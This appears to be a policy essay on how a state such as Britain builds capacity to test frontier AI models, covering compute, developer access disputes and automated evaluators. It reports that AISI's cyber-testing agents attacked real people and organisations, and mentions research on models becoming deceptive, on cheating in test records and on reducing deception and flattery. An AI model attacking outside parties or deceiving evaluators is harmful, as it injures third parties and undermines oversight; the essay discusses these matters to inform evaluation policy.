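In most evaluations the model runs on the developer's computers and the testers send it instructions over a network, so the state needs only ordinary machines to host the simulated targets. This is the cheapest way to test, but the developer could record the test questions or change the model between the test and the release. An agreement can forbid both, though a government would find it hard to check that the developer had complied.

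Other work requires hardware that the state controls. An evaluator can download an open-weight model and retrain it to see how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations need to run it themselves, unless the developer gives them special access. In a classified test, the questions must not reach a company's servers. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes how Geodesic Research and AISI trained small models from scratch to find out whether a model behaves worse after training on stories about deceptive AI. They needed to control all the training text, which no developer's service would have let them do.

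A state with its own hardware can also run open-weight models, which lets it study abilities close to the frontier without asking anyone for permission. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That delay is too long for deciding whether a closed model is safe to release, and testing a different model reveals little about the closed one's safeguards. But the delay gives the state enough time to build tests, train staff and warn power station operators about what attackers will soon be able to download.

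Testing advanced AI models takes only part of a supercomputer. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from Britain's public research funder, offers projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, where a GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models. The largest award would run 160 GPUs for a year. If one copy of a very large open model needed 16 GPUs, a testing team could run ten copies continuously. Training a new frontier model would take far more computing power, but a state can test other developers' models without training its own.

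The hardware also has to be secure. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents attacked real people and organisations. It tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. An agency that loses weeks in this way can miss a model's release, so security engineers are part of its testing capacity.

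### Owning and renting

Britain is combining owned and rented computing. Contracts Finder (2025), an official procurement site, describes a £250 million programme that paid for two public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice from the science department (DSIT), set out a plan to spend up to £250 million renting computing from cloud companies over a maximum of four years. The programme's official page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), added a call for cloud access in July.

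The choice depends mainly on how much of the time the chips would be working. Suppose a GPU costs K to buy and install, lasts T years and costs r for each hour it runs, while a rented one costs p per hour. Owning is cheaper if the share of hours in use is greater than

K / [8,760 × T × (p − r)]

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With invented but plausible figures of £40,000 for K, five years for T, £0.30 for r and £2 for p, the threshold is about 54 percent. Testing comes in bursts around model releases, so a machine that did nothing else would probably fall below that. Renting also gives users newer chips, which was one of the department's reasons for choosing it.

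Sharing a national supercomputer with other researchers keeps it in use, but testers have to compete for time. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that, in three months, start-ups asked one government scheme for more than 67 million GPU hours. That would occupy about 7,600 GPUs for a year, more than the roughly 5,400 in Isambard-AI. AISI has priority access to the public machines, but this is valuable only if AISI can displace other users at a few days' notice.

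A government that rents computing power may become a customer of the firms it oversees. Google develops frontier models and also rents out computing power. Of the other two large American cloud companies, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is also a partner in the programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models, and has used Mythos to search its own code for weaknesses.

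A company that rents computing power to the agency overseeing it is unlikely to sabotage a test, because doing so would risk a much larger business. It is more likely to serve its own AI teams first when chips are scarce. An American company might also have to cut off a foreign agency if the US government ordered it to. A government could reduce these risks by running its classified tests and its work on model internals on machines it owns, and renting the rest of its computing power from several firms.

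The British plan spreads the work among several cloud companies but creates a different dependence, because DSIT wants one supplier to choose and manage the others. This supplier may also provide its own computers. The US Coast Guard had a similar arrangement for its ships, in which the integrator could choose equipment from the companies that owned it. DSIT also relies on a consultancy for advice on buying computing. According to a contract notice on Stotles, a procurement database, an extension of that work "ensures continuity of knowledge", which departments usually get from their own experts.

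### Who could test Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and warned that the model's hacking abilities threatened cybersecurity worldwide. It gave the model to a small group of mostly American companies so they could fix their software before attackers got similar tools. Government agencies had very unequal access.

AISI published its own evaluation within a week of the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In the United States, the agency that helps defend power grids and other critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later, according to IFP. POLITICO (2026) asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's was talking to Anthropic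 about Mythos. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked from those talks but had not been able to run any tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the European Commission had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to the model without success. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June. ENISA began testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September, five months after the first announcement. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

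Law can't explain who had access in April, because AISI had no power to demand the model and the EU's powers did not begin until August. The law may have helped later. In May a Commission spokesman said the EU would use its new powers to get Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, and Anthropic made its offer the next month. But OpenAI shared a cyber model with the Commission before it had to, so the companies' choices also mattered. The Commission has not said whether the approaching deadline changed Anthropic's mind.

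AISI's relationship with Anthropic probably explains most of the difference in April. Expertise alone does not explain it, because the German and American cyber agencies employ many specialists and still had to wait. AISI also had specialists, but it had worked with Anthropic since 2024, reported weaknesses that the company then fixed, and had its tests ready to run. A developer that wants to limit the spread of a dangerous model has reason to prefer a tester it knows can keep the model secure and tell it something useful. AISI could hardly have built this relationship without its engineers.

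### Access as a form of hold-up

Five months later, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners without letting AISI test it first, despite their relationship. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release on 3 September.

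The US government was becoming more involved in such decisions. In June it temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In July, CNBC reported that it was dictating which organisations could use new frontier models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), although a White House official denied that it approved releases. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

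The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Access was restored 17 days after the first report, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI would have spent about £3 million in that time at its mid-2026 budget. Most of its staff presumably had other work, but a year-long ban would have left many of the institute's experts with nothing new to test.

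Because AISI depends on this access, a developer or its government could threaten to withdraw it unless AISI delayed an awkward report or ministers dropped a planned law. Nobody appears to have demanded anything from Britain in return for access. If someone did, Britain might accept any demand that would do less harm than losing the access would do to AISI's work.

Britain can depend less on developers by using open-weight models, AISI's own hardware and research that needs no developer's help, all of which would keep the team useful during a dispute. Dealing with several developers also helps, because a company that refuses while its rivals cooperate stands out, but this doesn't work if one government instructs them all. Written agreements could set notice periods and minimum testing times. Legislation would go further, but if a company's own government forbade what British law required,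 the company would have to break one country's rules or leave the British market.

The United States also loses something when it shuts AISI out. CAISI used AISI's simulated network to test Kimi K3, and American companies have improved their safeguards after AISI's reports. This mutual dependence may protect Britain better than a contract could, but it lasts only while AISI's tests are good enough for Americans to want them.

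Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help set requirements for British testing firms, which the national accreditation body would certify, and to do more research on verifying what AI systems and their developers do. This would make AISI more useful in a dispute. But AISI would be a poor judge of testing firms if its staff stopped testing frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against stretching its technical staff too thin.

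### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Dependence on AI companies has also caused difficulties for the American government. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

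Courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

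The Pentagon worried that, after a contract was signed, a supplier that kept control of its model could alter it or refuse a use the military needed. Anthropic worried that after signing it could not control a customer that accepted no limits. In contract theory terms, they were disputing residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government could also damage the company's other business.

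The dispute overlapped with the argument about testing. The appeals court ruled the day after Politico reported that the White House wanted American agencies to see new models before AISI did. One part of the US government wanted early access to Anthropic's models while another treated the company as a danger. Anthropic nevertheless kept cooperating, and said in September that it was coordinating with the government on who could use Mythos 5.1.

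A company in this position may worry that what it shows testers will reach officials who want to punish it. It might then give testers only the access it has promised and stop volunteering problems. A government that distrusts the company has just as much reason to doubt the company's own tests. In-house staff would let the government check those tests, but they could not make the company more open. Congress might help by restricting how agencies outside the testing centre can use the information the centre receives.

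The judges' concern about control also applies to evaluations, because a developer can change a model remotely after the government has tested it. Testers therefore need a way to confirm that the public is using the version they examined.

### Whether AI can replace the evaluators

If AI models could do the evaluators' work, a state would need fewer scarce engineers and more computing power, which is easier to buy. AISI already uses models to mark answers and search test records for cheating. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers also used them to look for security mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. Reading test records is an obvious task to automate because, according to IFP, evaluators may have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn why it succeeded or failed.

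AI can also do original research when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents knew which behaviour to reduce and had a score for measuring success, but an evaluator has no such score when checking a new model for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of.

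Models have done much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked them to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. If each pair counts once, random guessing would do that well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it. The experts may have been wrong about some pairs, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily mistaken. But the results give a government little reason to let a model decide which evaluation to trust.

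Automated evaluators would also make an agency more dependent on developers. The companies under examination make the best ones, and could change or withdraw them. A model might miss faults that it shares with the model it is checking, especially if the same company trained both. The agency could instead use a rival company's model, or run an open-weight model on its own hardware, though the open-weight model would be some months behind the best ones.

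Automation may not reduce the number of engineers an agency needs. If AI took over 70 percent of the work in each evaluation, a team could test about three times as many models with the same staff, or run the same tests with about a third of the people. An agency would probably need the extra tests, because models are arriving faster and tests go out of date within months. Its engineers would spend more time checking the automated work, and they could do that well only if they still ran some evaluations themselves.
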